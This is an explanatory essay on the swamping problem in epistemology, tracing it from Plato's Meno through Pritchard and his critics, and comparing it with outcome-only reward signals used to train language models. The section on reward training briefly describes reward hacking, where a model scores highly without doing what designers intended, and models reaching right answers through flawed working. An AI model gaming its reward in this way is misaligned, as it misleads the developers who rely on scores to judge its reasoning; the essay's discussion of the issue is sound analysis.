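# The Swamping Problem and Outcome-Only Training Signals

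## What is the swamping problem, and what is an outcome-only training signal?

The swamping problem is a puzzle in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. Most people think knowing something is better than merely being right about it. Many philosophers say the difference is that someone who knows something reached the truth by a reliable method, one that usually leads to truth. But if such a method is good only because it leads to truth, it is hard to see what it could add to a belief that is already true, since the value of the truth seems to swamp the value of the method.

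Engineers who train AI systems often reward a system solely for whether its final answer is right, regardless of the reasoning that came before. They face a similar question about whether it matters how the system reached that answer.

### The road to Larissa

The puzzle goes back to Plato's *Meno*, written around 385 BC. Socrates asks Meno to compare two guides to the town of Larissa. One knows the way, and the other has never been there but has a right opinion about which road to take. Meno agrees that the second man is "just as good" a guide as the first (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924).

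Meno suggests that the man who knows will always hit on the right way, while the man with a right opinion will do so only sometimes. Socrates replies that someone whose opinion is always right will always be right, and Meno gives in and wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more than right opinion. Meno's suggestion comes close to the modern theories that run into the swamping problem, because it appeals to a success rate. Socrates answers by holding fixed that the opinion is right, and the success rate then makes no difference to reaching Larissa.

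Plato then has Socrates offer his own answer by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor. The statues were supposed to run away unless their owner tied them down. Similarly, true opinions do only good while they stay, but they slip out of the soul unless their owner fastens them "with causal reasoning", that is, works out why they are true. They then become knowledge, and they last. *The Value of Knowledge*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example. If the road to Larissa at first seems to run the wrong way, a traveller with only a true opinion may lose confidence, while one who knows the way is less likely to be troubled.

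This is a sensible account of why knowledge is useful, but a few lines later Socrates repeats that right opinion is no less useful than knowledge for action. The tether affects how long an opinion lasts, and a traveller whose opinion lasts without it still gets to Larissa. Knowledge may also not be the more lasting of the two. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* points out that a dogmatist can cling to an unsupported true belief harder than a knower would, since people who believe for good reasons tend to reconsider when they meet good evidence against their beliefs. One reply, which the encyclopedia credits to Timothy Williamson, restricts the claim that knowledge lasts longer to people whose cognitive faculties are working properly. But some faculties serve survival more than truth. A creature that becomes firmly convinced of a predator at every sudden noise will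 usually be wrong, even though its alarm system may be working perfectly well.

Why is knowledge worth more than mere true belief? Philosophers call this underlying question the Meno problem, or the primary value problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example than Plato's. Steve believes that the Yankees are a good baseball team because he thinks their pinstriped uniforms look sharp. Yolanda believes it because she knows the team's statistics. Both are right and would do equally well betting on the Yankees, but most of us would rather be in Yolanda's position. A philosopher can try to justify this preference, or concede that it is mistaken and explain why people have it anyway.

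### Value, knowledge and kinds of process

A thing has instrumental value when it is valuable only because it leads to something else of value, and final value when it is valuable for its own sake. Money has instrumental value, since it is good only for what people can get with it. People want health for itself as well as for what it helps them do, so it has final value.

Epistemic value is value from the standpoint of getting at the truth, as distinct from practical, moral or overall value. A correct belief about the number of tiles on a station floor has epistemic value even if nobody will ever need the number. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard, who has done much to clarify the swamping problem, observes in *Veritism and Epistemic Value* (2016) that something can be epistemically good without being good in general, and that holding reliably formed true beliefs might even go against a person's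 practical interests.

Veritism is the view that true belief is the only fundamental epistemic good. On this view, a historian's checking a date in a second archive is epistemically worthwhile only because checking tends to get dates right. The name comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who defends the view. *In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant 2013) lists several other labels for it, including "epistemic instrumentalism" and Pritchard's "epistemic value T-monism", where the T stands for truth.

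Veritism is a claim about what is valuable, whereas process reliabilism defines knowledge as, roughly, true belief produced by a process that usually yields true beliefs. Goldman, again the view's most influential defender, proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified when it comes from such a process. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, he counts distinct memory, attentive viewing and valid deduction as reliable, and guessing, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation as unreliable. On this view, Yolanda's belief would count as knowledge and Steve's would not.

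The "roughly" is there because of cases like one Edmund Gettier described in 1963. Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and validly deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and well supported, but few philosophers would say that he knows it. Reliabilists therefore tend to add a condition to rule out luck. The value problem already arises for reliability alone, so the simple version of the theory is enough to state it.

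Reliability is an average over many cases, so we need to distinguish types from tokens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens* calls a type "a general sort of thing", and its tokens are its particular concrete instances. Reading a clock is a type of process, and your reading of the kitchen clock at five past eight this morning is a token of it. That single reading has no success rate, because it gave you only one belief, which was either true or false. When reliabilists call your reading reliable, they mean that it belongs to a type whose tokens mostly yield true beliefs. The swamping problem is about what, if anything, this fact about the type adds to the value of your one belief, if that belief is true.

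### Two cups of coffee

The best-known illustration of the problem comes from Linda Zagzebski (2003), in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*. A reliable espresso maker is good because espresso is good. Reliability has no value of its own and is good only when the product is good. Nobody values a tap for dripping reliably, because nobody wants the drips. Zagzebski then argues that a reliable source does not make its product any better. An espresso is no better for having come from a reliable machine, and a beautiful garden is no less beautiful if an unreliable gardener planted it. By the same reasoning, a true belief is no worse for having come from an unreliable source.

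Pritchard sharpens the example by comparing two cups of coffee that are both delicious and identical in smell, texture, colour and everything else. A reliable machine made one, and the other came from an unreliable machine that happened to make good coffee this once. If you are satisfied that the two cups are identical, it seems that you should not care which you get.

The example's claim is only about the cup of coffee already on the table. Nobody in this debate denies that the reliable machine is the better one to own, and someone choosing between the machines, or wondering about tomorrow's coffee, has good reason to care about reliability.

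Now put true beliefs in place of the cups. Two people truly believe that this is the road to Larissa, one by careful map-reading and the other by a lucky guess. If the map-reader's method matters only as a means to the truth, and both of them already have the truth, the map-reader's belief seems to be worth no more than the guesser's. For a simple reliabilist, though, the map-reader knows and the guesser does not. Knowledge then seems to be worth no more than a lucky guess that came out right, which most people find very hard to accept. (Pritchard turns this line of thought into an argument with explicit premises, and critics have attacked it at several points.)

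### How a language model learns from rewards

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each fragment that might come next. A very large set of adjustable numbers, the model's parameters, determines those probabilities, and the rule that the parameters fix is called the model's policy. Given a problem, the model writes its answer by drawing one fragment after another according to the policy. Because the drawing is partly random, the same problem can lead to different answers on different attempts. (Computer scientists call the fragments "tokens" too, which is a different use of the word from the philosophers'.)

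In reinforcement learning, the model samples some answers to a problem, and a scorer gives each answer a number, called the reward. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely. This process doesn't require an example solution. What the model learns depends heavily on what the scorer evaluates.

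An outcome-only signal is based solely on the final result, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward scores the steps the model took to reach the result. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) describes an outcome-only signal in which a program extracts the final number from the model's response and compares it with the known solution, regardless of the reasoning path. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check.) The paper also tests blends of the two signals, ranging from nine parts process and one part outcome to the reverse.

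DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained largely on outcomes. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward with two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checked whether the answer was correct. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside a box, so that a simple rule could verify it. The format part checked whether the model had placed its reasoning between designated markers. The signal was therefore not strictly outcome-only, but neither part assessed the quality of the reasoning.

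DeepSeek's developers used no neural network to score reasoning tasks, whether by outcome or by step. They had noticed that large-scale training with a neural scorer tends to end in reward hacking, in which the model finds ways to score highly without doing what the designers wanted. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the checker is trustworthy, but they carry no direct information about which steps were useful. Process rewards offer that finer guidance, but usually through a learned model that can be biased or poorly calibrated. Engineers can therefore choose an outcome-only signal for practical reasons, without believing that reasoning is worthless.

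### One right answer, reached twice

Suppose a model has to work out how many pencils a school has left after buying 6 boxes of 14 and handing out 9. The model samples two solutions, and the process reward is the share of a solution's steps that are correct.

| | First step | Second step | Answer | Outcome reward | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 6 × 14 = 84 | 84 − 9 = 75 | 75 | 1 | 1 |
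| Flawed solution | 6 × 14 = 86 | 86 − 9 = 75 | 75 | 1 | 0 |

The flawed solution makes a multiplication error that gives a result 2 too high, then subtracts 2 too many, so the errors cancel and the final answer is correct. Scoring only the last number gives both solutions the same reward, so training pushes the policy towards both. If each line is checked instead, the correct solution gets full marks and the flawed one gets none.

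Real models do produce such solutions. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues correct answers that a small model trained on outcome rewards reached through unsound working. One illustration reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes, a method that fails for nearly every other fraction. In another, the working gives x = −5 when x is really 5, but the question asks only for the absolute value of x, so the answer 5 is correct. Mang and colleagues note that outcome-based training rewards any path that ends in the correct answer.

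But not every such error makes the right answer a fluke. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) classifies 24 pieces of written reasoning in which a model made a mistake but reached a correct answer. Eight of the mistakes were in an exploratory detour or were corrected before the conclusion, seven concerned side claims, and another seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the requested conclusion. Only two of the 24 offered no valid argument for the answer. The sample is small, and deciding what counts as an error in exploratory reasoning takes judgement, but the results suggest that finding a mistake in the working is different from finding that the model got lucky. The pencil solution was lucky, because its first error would have led to 77 if the second had not happened to undo it.

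The two pencil solutions are much like the two cups of coffee. Both reach the correct answer, 75, so both earn the same outcome reward, and we can again ask whether anything of value has been missed. Zagzebski and Pritchard were writing about beliefs, however, and it takes further argument to show that any of their conclusions apply to scoring a machine's answers.

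## How does Pritchard's argument work?

Philosophers had been discussing the swamping problem for more than a decade before Pritchard wrote about it. He set it out as a short argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He also came to think that most people had used it against the wrong view, and that its conclusion is much less alarming than it looks.

### Home runs, dreams and chocolate

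Michael DePaul made the point in 1993 with a baseball example, recalled in DePaul and Grimm's *Review Essay on Jonathan Kvanvig's The Value of Knowledge* (2007). A game-winning home run is worth no more when a dependable power hitter hits it than when a player who usually hits only singles does.

Ward Jones reached a similar result in 1997 by a more general route. He described epistemic instrumentalists, who take true belief as the goal and grade ways of forming beliefs by how well they serve it. Reliabilists do this, and Jones thought it left them unable to say why knowledge is better than true belief. He didn't think this made reliabilism false. Patton (2024), in *The Value of Knowledge and its Problems*, reads him as saying that a definition of knowledge need not explain why knowledge is valuable, because the value may lie in things that come with knowledge but aren't part of its definition.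 Patton complains that hardly anyone took up Jones's paper, and that neither Zagzebski nor Kvanvig cites it.

Richard Swinburne compared a scientist who believes something on the evidence with a person who believes the same thing because of a dream. He thought the scientist's belief was better, and concluded that being justified must be good in itself. Zagzebski's espresso example came next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this first wave of modern work was largely about whether swamping was a problem for reliabilism in particular.

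People usually credit Jonathan Kvanvig with the name, which he used in a 2003 book on the value of knowledge. He attributed the problem to Swinburne, though DePaul and Grimm trace it to DePaul's book and to earlier work by Zagzebski. The name doesn't suit every version of the problem. Berker (2011), in a Harvard seminar handout, points out that a bad espresso is no better for having come from a good machine. On Zagzebski's view, then, the machine's reliability presumably never added value to any cup, so the good taste had no such value to swamp.

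In *The Swamping Problem Redux*, Kvanvig (2011) says the problem arises because value isn't always additive. Adding one valuable thing to another may not produce anything better than the first thing alone.

In Kvanvig's example, you are in Waco, Texas, and want chocolate. You find two accurate lists online, one of places that sell chocolate and one of places that are likely to sell it. The second list is based on correlations, such as that shops with hard candy tend to have chocolate too. Now imagine a third list, of places that both sell chocolate and are likely to. If all you care about is chocolate, the third list is no better than the first. Kvanvig concludes that truth together with likelihood of truth is not preferable to truth alone. *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (Olsson 2009) quotes this conclusion before criticising it.

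The blog post *Chance Neutrality and the Swamping Problem for Reliabilism* (2017) gives a lottery version of the argument. You find a ticket in the street that comes from either a 10-ticket lottery or a 100-ticket lottery. Suppose each lottery has one winning ticket, worth £100. Your ticket is worth £10 on average if it comes from the small lottery and £1 if it comes from the large one, so you should hope it comes from the small one. Then you learn that your ticket has won. It is now worth £100 either way, so it would be irrational to keep hoping that it came from the small lottery.

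We can write the same thing for beliefs. Let V be 1 if a belief is true and 0 if it is false, and compare a method that is right 90% of the time with one that is right 10% of the time:

- E(V | good method) = 0.9, while E(V | bad method) = 0.1
- E(V | good method, true) = E(V | bad method, true) = 1

Here E stands for the expected value given what follows the bar. The method matters a great deal until we learn that the belief is true, and then it stops mattering. That happens only because V depends on nothing except truth. Someone who thinks a belief can be good in other ways will reject that choice of V, and the calculation gives them no reason to accept it.

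Kvanvig's lists also don't fully capture reliabilism, which requires that a reliable process produced the true belief, not just that the belief was likely to be true. Kvanvig anticipated this objection and replied that if likelihood adds nothing, it is hard to see why being caused by the thing responsible for the likelihood would add something. Olsson thinks this begs the question, since the chocolate example leaves out everything about a reliable process except its bearing on the one belief being evaluated. His alternative depends on the beliefs the process will produce later. The post *Challenging the Swamping Premise* (2007) presents the two lists and the espresso machine as two defences of one premise, which seems right. They are examples in which the premise looks true, and a different example might make it look false.

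### The argument against reliabilism

In paraphrase, Pritchard's version for reliabilism runs like this:

- P1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, and an item already has that good, then the property makes the item no more valuable.
- P2. Being reliably formed is valuable in a belief only as a means to the belief's being true.
- C1. So a reliably formed true belief is no more valuable than a mere true belief.
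- P3. Knowledge is reliably formed true belief.
- C2. So knowledge is no more valuable than mere true belief.

P1, the Swamping Thesis, is a general claim about means and ends that applies to coffee and home runs as much as to beliefs. The map-reader's true belief about the road to Larissa shows how P1 and P2 lead to C1. According to P2, her careful map-reading matters only as a means to truth, and her belief is already true. Her case therefore meets both conditions in P1, so the map-reading makes her belief no more valuable than the guesser's. This reasoning doesn't depend on maps or roads, so it applies to any reliably formed true belief.

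(The word "only" in P2 matters. Pritchard leaves it out of his own wording of this premise, but P1 says nothing about properties that are valuable in some additional way, so the argument needs it.)

C2 follows by substitution. If knowledge just is reliably formed true belief, then whatever C1 says about the one is true of the other.

Pritchard advises Goldman not to rely on rejecting P3, although it looks like the easiest premise to reject. Goldman doesn't accept P3, because he may need a further condition to rule out Gettier cases, so C2 doesn't strictly follow on his view. But C1 is already embarrassing, because reliability is the main thing reliabilists add to true belief, and it's odd to make so much of a property that adds no value. The extra condition doesn't seem to help either. If being reliably formed doesn't make a true belief better, it's unclear why being free of Gettier-style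 luck would. A more general version of the argument also doesn't use P3 at all.

### The argument against veritism

The reasoning above assumes only one thing about reliability, that it is valued for the sake of truth. Someone could reject reliabilism, hold that knowledge requires good evidence, and still think that good evidence matters only because it tends to lead to the truth. We could then replace "reliably formed" with "justified" throughout and get an equally good argument that a justified true belief is no better than a lucky true belief.

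Pritchard therefore restates the argument with two premises:

- P1\*. The Swamping Thesis, exactly as before.
- P2\*. Every epistemic property of a belief is valuable only as a means to true belief. (This is veritism.)
- C\*. So knowledge is no more valuable than mere true belief.

Knowledge is true belief plus something else, such as reliability, justification, freedom from luck or some combination of them. By P2\*, the something else is valuable only as a means to true belief. Since a piece of knowledge is already a true belief, the something else adds no value, by P1\*. The argument doesn't depend on a particular definition of knowledge, so changing the definition won't block it.

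Pritchard's footnotes make P2\* easier to defend in two ways. They exclude being true from the "epistemic properties", since otherwise veritism would make truth a means to itself. They also note that the argument could use a weaker premise, because it requires only that the properties that turn a true belief into knowledge be mere means.

On Pritchard's account, veritists face the problem even if they reject reliabilism, while reliabilists who think reliability is good for its own sake do not. Kvanvig also argues that the problem affects theories that explain knowledge by its social role of marking dependable sources of information, even though those theories set out to explain why knowledge matters.

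### Three claims that cannot all be true

In *What is the swamping problem?*, Pritchard (2011) combines the argument's premises with the denial of its unwelcome conclusion. These claims cannot all be true, so he asks which one is the least painful to give up.

He begins with the slogan that belief aims at truth. He doesn't mean that people go around intending to form true beliefs, since most beliefs are involuntary. He means that an attitude has to be sensitive to signs of truth and falsity to count as a belief at all. If you know you have overwhelming reason to think something is false and cling to it anyway, you are engaged in something more like wishful thinking. It is then natural to judge beliefs chiefly by whether they are true, which makes veritism attractive. The trouble is that these three claims are inconsistent:

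- Veritism: the epistemic properties of a belief are valuable only as means to true belief.
- The Swamping Thesis: a mere means adds no value to something that already has the end.
- The superiority of knowledge: knowledge is at least sometimes epistemically better than mere true belief.

The last claim only has to be that knowledge is sometimes better than true belief. If the swamping argument works, knowledge is never better, so one convincing case where it is better would refute the argument. Pritchard also doesn't find it plausible that knowledge is always better. Someone who defends the value of knowledge can accept that knowing the number of tiles on a station floor is no better than guessing it correctly.

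Rejecting the Swamping Thesis requires showing that a means can still add value after its end has been achieved. Pritchard tests this by asking whether you would pay more for a cup of coffee from a reliable machine than for an equally good cup from an unreliable one, and most people wouldn't. Critics have looked for examples in which a thing's history does seem to matter, and they may have found some, but they must then explain why beliefs are like those examples and unlike coffee.

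Rejecting veritism raises a different problem, because the critic must then say what is epistemically good besides truth. Kvanvig is scornful of this. DePaul and Grimm, who don't share his view, report that he compares it to a baseball fan counting how often a batter touches home plate on the way to first base, and insisting that a high score matters even though it has nothing to do with winning. A critic of veritism has to explain why justification isn't like that. There may be an easier solution. Sylvan, in *Truth Monism Without Teleology*, keeps truth as the only fundamental epistemic value but denies that things can get their value from truth only by being a means to it. He concedes, however, that simple reliabilists can't use this to rescue their account of knowledge.

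The remaining option is to reject the superiority of knowledge, which Dutant calls "Meno's Thesis" and many philosophers accept. Rejecting it would mean that the lucky guesser does just as well as the map-reader in terms of getting at the truth. It would also leave unexplained why nearly everyone thinks otherwise.

### Epistemic value and overall value

Pritchard gives up the superiority of knowledge over true belief, and he thinks little is lost by doing so. His reason, given in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, is that the premises don't support C\*, the unqualified claim that knowledge is no more valuable than true belief. Veritism is a view about epistemic value, so P2\* covers only how epistemic properties get their epistemic value. The premises therefore support only a weaker conclusion, which Pritchard labels C\*\*, that knowledge is no more *epistemically* valuable than true belief.

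He compares this with a point of Peter Geach's about adjectives. A big flea is big for a flea, and we can't infer that it is a flea and also big. Similarly, two things can be equally good from the standpoint of getting at the truth while one of them is much better overall. Knowledge might have practical benefits that mere true belief lacks, or it might be part of living well. A veritist can accept all of this. Goldman had said that a theory of knowledge would be in serious trouble if it were incompatible with knowledge having extra value. By that test, Pritchard thinks, Goldman's theory passes, and Goldman never needed the more elaborate replies he had worked out. (Goldman wrote a response and was unconvinced.)

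It helps here to separate three claims that people often run together:

- Reliable processes are worthless.
- Reliability adds nothing to a belief that is already true.
- Knowledge is worth no more, all things considered, than mere true belief.

Nobody in this debate believes that reliable processes are worthless, and P2 would make no sense if they were. At most, the argument establishes the Swamping Thesis applied to belief, which is that reliability adds nothing to a true belief. Showing that knowledge is worth no more than true belief all things considered would also require showing that it has no extra practical, moral or other value, which neither version of the argument addresses.

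Whether Pritchard has solved the problem or accepted it depends on which problem we mean. Meno asks why anyone should prize knowledge more than right opinion, and Pritchard has shown that veritists are free to answer that question. *All swamping, no problem* (Bjelde, 2020) asks why knowledge is *epistemically* better than true belief when it is no more true. Pritchard's answer is that it isn't better, so he accepts the swamping argument. He makes its conclusion less troubling, but someone who was sure that the map-reader's belief is better as a belief will feel that he has changed the subject.

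He also needs to identify and argue for the practical benefits that knowledge adds to true belief, though there may well be some. The Swamping Thesis is about means in general, so it applies to practical value too. Someone who correctly guesses the way to Larissa also gets there, so any added benefit must come from something that a true belief doesn't already guarantee, such as keeping your nerve when the road seems to turn the wrong way.

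The non-practical options are harder for Pritchard himself. In *The Value Problem for Knowledge* (2010), he says that all the value problems would seemingly go away if knowledge had final value. But he has argued elsewhere that knowledge in general does not have final value, so he can't reasonably use this answer himself, though he can offer it to other veritists.

### Pritchard's later defence, and Sosa's reply

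*In Defence of Veritism* (Pritchard, 2021) returns to the argument and adds a second defence of veritism. Pritchard now says that the argument is a good objection to veritism only if we accept two further assumptions, and that neither is credible. The first is that a lack of extra epistemic value would be worrying, which he answers as before. The second is that we must consider only the single true belief.

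If you are justified in believing that this is the road to Larissa, you will also have some other true beliefs, such as that the map shows a road here and that the map is recent. Someone who guessed the road correctly may have none of these. A person who cared only about truth would therefore choose your position, because it includes more true beliefs. Pritchard thinks the coffee example is misleading because choosing the cup from the reliable machine doesn't get you any extra cups.

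This is ingenious, but it fits poorly with his earlier reply to Goldman and Erik Olsson. They had argued that a reliably formed true belief is better because it makes future true beliefs more likely. Pritchard accused them of confusing the value of the machine with the value of the cup, since the question was whether this particular belief was any better. He could now face much the same complaint, because his argument also places the extra value in other beliefs. There is a real difference, since his are present beliefs that support the original one, while theirs come later. But Pritchard himself grants that if we look at that belief alone, veritism really does make a justified true belief no better, epistemically, than an unjustified one.

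Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, doubts that justification always brings further true beliefs with it. Some beliefs seem to be justified without resting on other beliefs. In other cases the supporting beliefs are false. Sosa's example is a brain in a vat, which gets all its experiences from a machine and so is thoroughly mistaken about its surroundings. One of its beliefs might be well supported by its apparent perceptions and also happen to be true. The justification for that belief would add no other true beliefs.

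Sosa offers these as difficulties that Pritchard would need to address. A veritist might dismiss the brain in a vat as too unusual to matter, but beliefs that don't rest on other beliefs are a more serious difficulty, especially for a reliabilist. When you see that it is raining, a reliable process gives you a true belief without your needing to reason from anything. If justification brings extra truths only when it consists of reasons, Pritchard's new defence works least well for the simple, automatic kinds of reliability that reliabilists favour most.

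Sosa is equally brief about the appeal to other kinds of value. The objection can simply be restated so that it is about epistemic value from the start, and he thinks it would then be about as problematic as before. This seems right as far as it goes. Pritchard would say that the restated conclusion is harmless, and Sosa would say that it isn't, because success through competence is better than success through luck even when we are judging a belief purely as a belief. (Sosa's own solution is to treat beliefs as attempts that a person makes, which are less easy to separate from their source than cups of coffee are.)

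Pritchard has a reply to people who feel that knowing must be epistemically better than merely believing something true. He compares knowing to a chef's tasting her food. She tastes it to find out whether it is delicious, so tasting is a means to her goal rather than a goal in itself. Likewise, we want to know the truth, and not merely believe it, only because knowing is how we make sure that we have it. This gives veritists a decent explanation of why knowledge seems better. It also fits the swamping argument well, because checking is useful only while it is still an open question whether we are right.

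Greco (2021), in *Pritchard's Case for Veritism*, resists the idea that knowledge serves truth only as a means. He argues that true belief is part of knowledge rather than a product of it. Pritchard now proposes to work out what is epistemically good by asking what an intellectually virtuous inquirer would want, partly to explain why a deep truth about the universe is worth more than a truth about the twelfth item on a café menu. He says that such a person wants truth, especially weighty truth. Greco thinks that she would also want knowledge for its own sake, and finds it just as plausible that she wants knowledge, understanding and wisdom as well as truth. Here the two are reporting different intuitions about her.

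McCraw (2022), in *Duncan Pritchard on the Epistemic Value of Truth*, argues that Pritchard abandons veritism by appealing to virtue. On McCraw's reading, the "substantial" truths that the virtuous person wants are truths she hasn't reached by luck, so well-grounded true belief has final epistemic value, rather than true belief as such. Pritchard's 2021 paper, however, describes weighty truths as the ones that help us grasp the nature of things, and a person could presumably reach one of those by luck. If McCraw is right, the swamping argument can't begin, because the lucky guesser doesn't yet have the good that was supposed to do the swamping.

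## Does a means always stop adding value once its end is secured?

Pritchard's argument rests on the Swamping Thesis, the principle that once an item has some good, a mere means to that good adds no further value to it. The thesis looks obvious in the coffee example, but it is meant to hold in every case, so a single clear exception would refute it, and critics have proposed several.

### Tickets, watches and flats

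If you own a lottery ticket that is going to win a boat in Friday's draw, then on Thursday the ticket is a means to owning the boat. Once you have the boat, you can throw the ticket away. Dutant, who takes the example from the philosophers J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis, says that adding the ticket's value to the boat's would count the boat's value twice.

A good Rolex is worth more than an otherwise identical Casio, but not because a reliable maker is a means to a good watch. In *Veritism Unswamped*, Sylvan attributes the extra value to the Rolex's status and higher resale value. These benefits come with the maker's reputation, and someone who could neither sell the watch nor impress anyone with it would have no reason to prefer it.

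Carter and Jarvis offer two exceptions of their own. A winning ticket stays useful after the draw, because you have to show it to collect the prize. Dutant answers that you don't yet have the boat, so the end is still to come. A losing ticket also seems to be worth something to you until you hear the result. Dutant thinks this is only an appearance, and compares it with a disgruntled employee who sticks pins in a doll to hurt the boss. If the pins do nothing, they were never a means to anything, whatever the employee believed. Similarly, if someone tells you that your ticket has lost, you don't accuse them of destroying its value. (You could have sold it to someone equally ignorant, but then it would have been a means to money and not to a boat.)

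Carter, Jarvis and Rubin (2013), in *Knowledge*, present the hardest case for the view that a means stops adding value once its end is secured. Bertie's flat is tastefully decorated, conveniently located and well maintained. Maintenance is valuable as a means to a pleasant home, and Bertie's home is already pleasant, yet good maintenance still seems to make it better. They think the coffee example misleads us because making a cup of coffee comes to an end, while looking after a flat does not. While two machines are still brewing, you would choose the reliable machine's coffee even if the two brews were identical so far, since the unreliable machine might still ruin its batch.

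They argue that beliefs are more like flats. Acquiring a belief is an event, but having one is an ongoing state in which a person has to keep managing the belief as new evidence comes in. How she acquired it can still matter, just as a clever design benefits a house after the architect has finished.

Dutant replies that the example conflates two times. Maintaining the flat today is a means to its being pleasant tomorrow, so again the end is not yet secure, even though the flat is pleasant today. Suppose a demolition crew will flatten the building tonight. The well-maintained flat then seems no better than a neglected one that is just as pleasant today. Bertie might sensibly keep maintaining it if he hadn't heard about the demolition, but he would be wasting his effort. Dutant therefore adds times to the thesis. Under the revised thesis, if a property that something has at one time is valuable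 only as a means to a good at a particular time, then having both is no better than having that good alone.

Dutant seems right about the doomed flat, but his repair weakens the thesis. He accepts that a pleasant, well-maintained flat is ordinarily better today than a pleasant one that is falling apart, because a flat's pleasantness today doesn't swamp the value of its prospects. The repaired thesis therefore allows that a true belief could also be better today because of what its source is likely to produce later.

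### Carter and Jarvis's argument

Carter and Jarvis make a more ambitious argument in *Against Swamping* (2012). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think anyone who accepts the Swamping Thesis should also accept what they call the Swamping Thesis Complement. The Complement is the claim that a mere means adds no value to an item that has already failed to have the good in question.

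The examples that support the thesis seem to support the Complement equally well. If your ticket has lost, having a ticket and no boat is no better than having no boat. If your coffee is terrible, it is little comfort that an excellent machine made it.

Put together, in paraphrase, the two principles give this argument:

1. Justification is epistemically valuable only as a means to true belief.
2. Every belief is either true or not true.
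3. If a belief is true, its justification adds no epistemic value, by the Swamping Thesis.
4. If a belief is not true, its justification adds no epistemic value, by the Complement.
5. So justification never adds epistemic value to any belief.

The same reasoning applies to any "non-factive" property, meaning one that a false belief can have. Carter and Jarvis find the conclusion unacceptable and blame the Swamping Thesis.

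The conclusion is less drastic than it sounds, because people who accept it can still care a great deal about having methods that produce more true beliefs.

Anyone who accepts the conclusion can't prefer one false belief to another because it is better justified. Suppose a doctor runs careful tests, but the results mislead her into making the wrong diagnosis. A quack makes the same wrong diagnosis from the colour of the patient's socks. Most people would say the doctor's belief is better. Those who accept the conclusion have to reply that the doctor and her methods are better, but her belief isn't.

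### The premise that Dutant found missing

Dutant accepts both the Swamping Thesis and the Complement, but objects that the argument is invalid. The opening premise is about true belief in general, but to apply the Swamping Thesis to a particular belief, we need to know that its justification is a means only to the truth of *that* belief at *that* time. Even if money is valuable only as a means to happiness, having it now need not be valuable only as a means to being happy now, since you might spend it next year. Similarly, justification might be a means to keeping a true belief in future, or to getting other true beliefs.

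The argument therefore needs an extra premise:

- If a property is epistemically valuable only as a means to true belief, then it is valuable in a belief at a given time only as a means to the truth of that belief at that time.

Someone who finds the conclusion absurd can now reject this premise. They can also reject the premise that justification is valuable only as a means, as Sylvan does. Either way, they can keep the Swamping Thesis. (Pritchard's argument against veritism has the same gap, because veritism as he states it is also about true belief in general.)

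The extra premise has some support, though. Dutant borrows an example in the style of the philosopher Roderick Firth, in which a demon gives you four hundred good beliefs every time you form a false belief about pelicans. Your false belief is then a very good means to truth, but it doesn't seem any better as a belief. You might conclude that only a belief's own truth can make it epistemically good. Nothing would then get epistemic value by being a means, which Dutant thinks you could accept. Money and maintenance would still be valuable as means, and a belief could still be epistemically good in some other way.

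He also suggests why the conclusion seems worse than it is. In an example from Christian Piller, a lottery has been drawn but the result hasn't been announced, and you may take either a large pile of tickets or a small one. The small pile is better to have because it contains the winning ticket, but given what you know, you ought to take the large one. You would be choosing as you ought without getting anything more valuable.

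Dutant thinks knowledge is like this. If you know that this is the road to Larissa, what you know guarantees that you are right to believe it. A lucky guesser has no such guarantee. You therefore believe as you ought in a way that he doesn't, and people are tempted to describe this by calling your belief better. The explanation works only if there is a kind of "ought" that depends on what people know rather than on what they reasonably believe, which Dutant assumes more than he argues for. But it does show how someone could deny that knowledge has extra value without thinking that people who believe it does are simply confused.

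### Evidence as the basic good

Carter and Jarvis claimed that the Swamping Thesis causes trouble whether or not truth is the only basic epistemic good. Sylvan gives a case that supports them. Suppose knowledge is the basic good instead. The doctor's mistaken diagnosis isn't knowledge, so, by the Complement, it is no better for coming from a process that usually yields knowledge. The doctor's belief and the quack's are again equal in value.

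Joseph Bjelde offers evidence monism as a counterexample in *All swamping, no problem*. On this view, the sole fundamental epistemic value is evidence, not truth. If evidential support is itself the basic good in a belief, it isn't a means to some further epistemic good, so the Swamping Thesis doesn't apply to it. The doctor's belief is then better than the quack's, and the map-reader's is better than the guesser's, because only the doctor and the map-reader have beliefs that the evidence supports. An evidence monist can therefore accept both of Carter and Jarvis's principles without concluding that justification is worthless.

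So the absurdity, if it is one, depends on both the Swamping Thesis and what we treat as the basic good. Bjelde goes further and argues that, on a standard account of fundamental value, the swamping problem is a reason to prefer evidence monism to veritism.

That seems a serious drawback. If evidence is all that fundamentally matters, a well-supported false belief seems epistemically as good as an equally well-supported true one. It also becomes hard to explain why anyone should follow the evidence, since an evidence monist can't give the obvious answer that evidence is epistemically valuable because it tends to lead to the truth.

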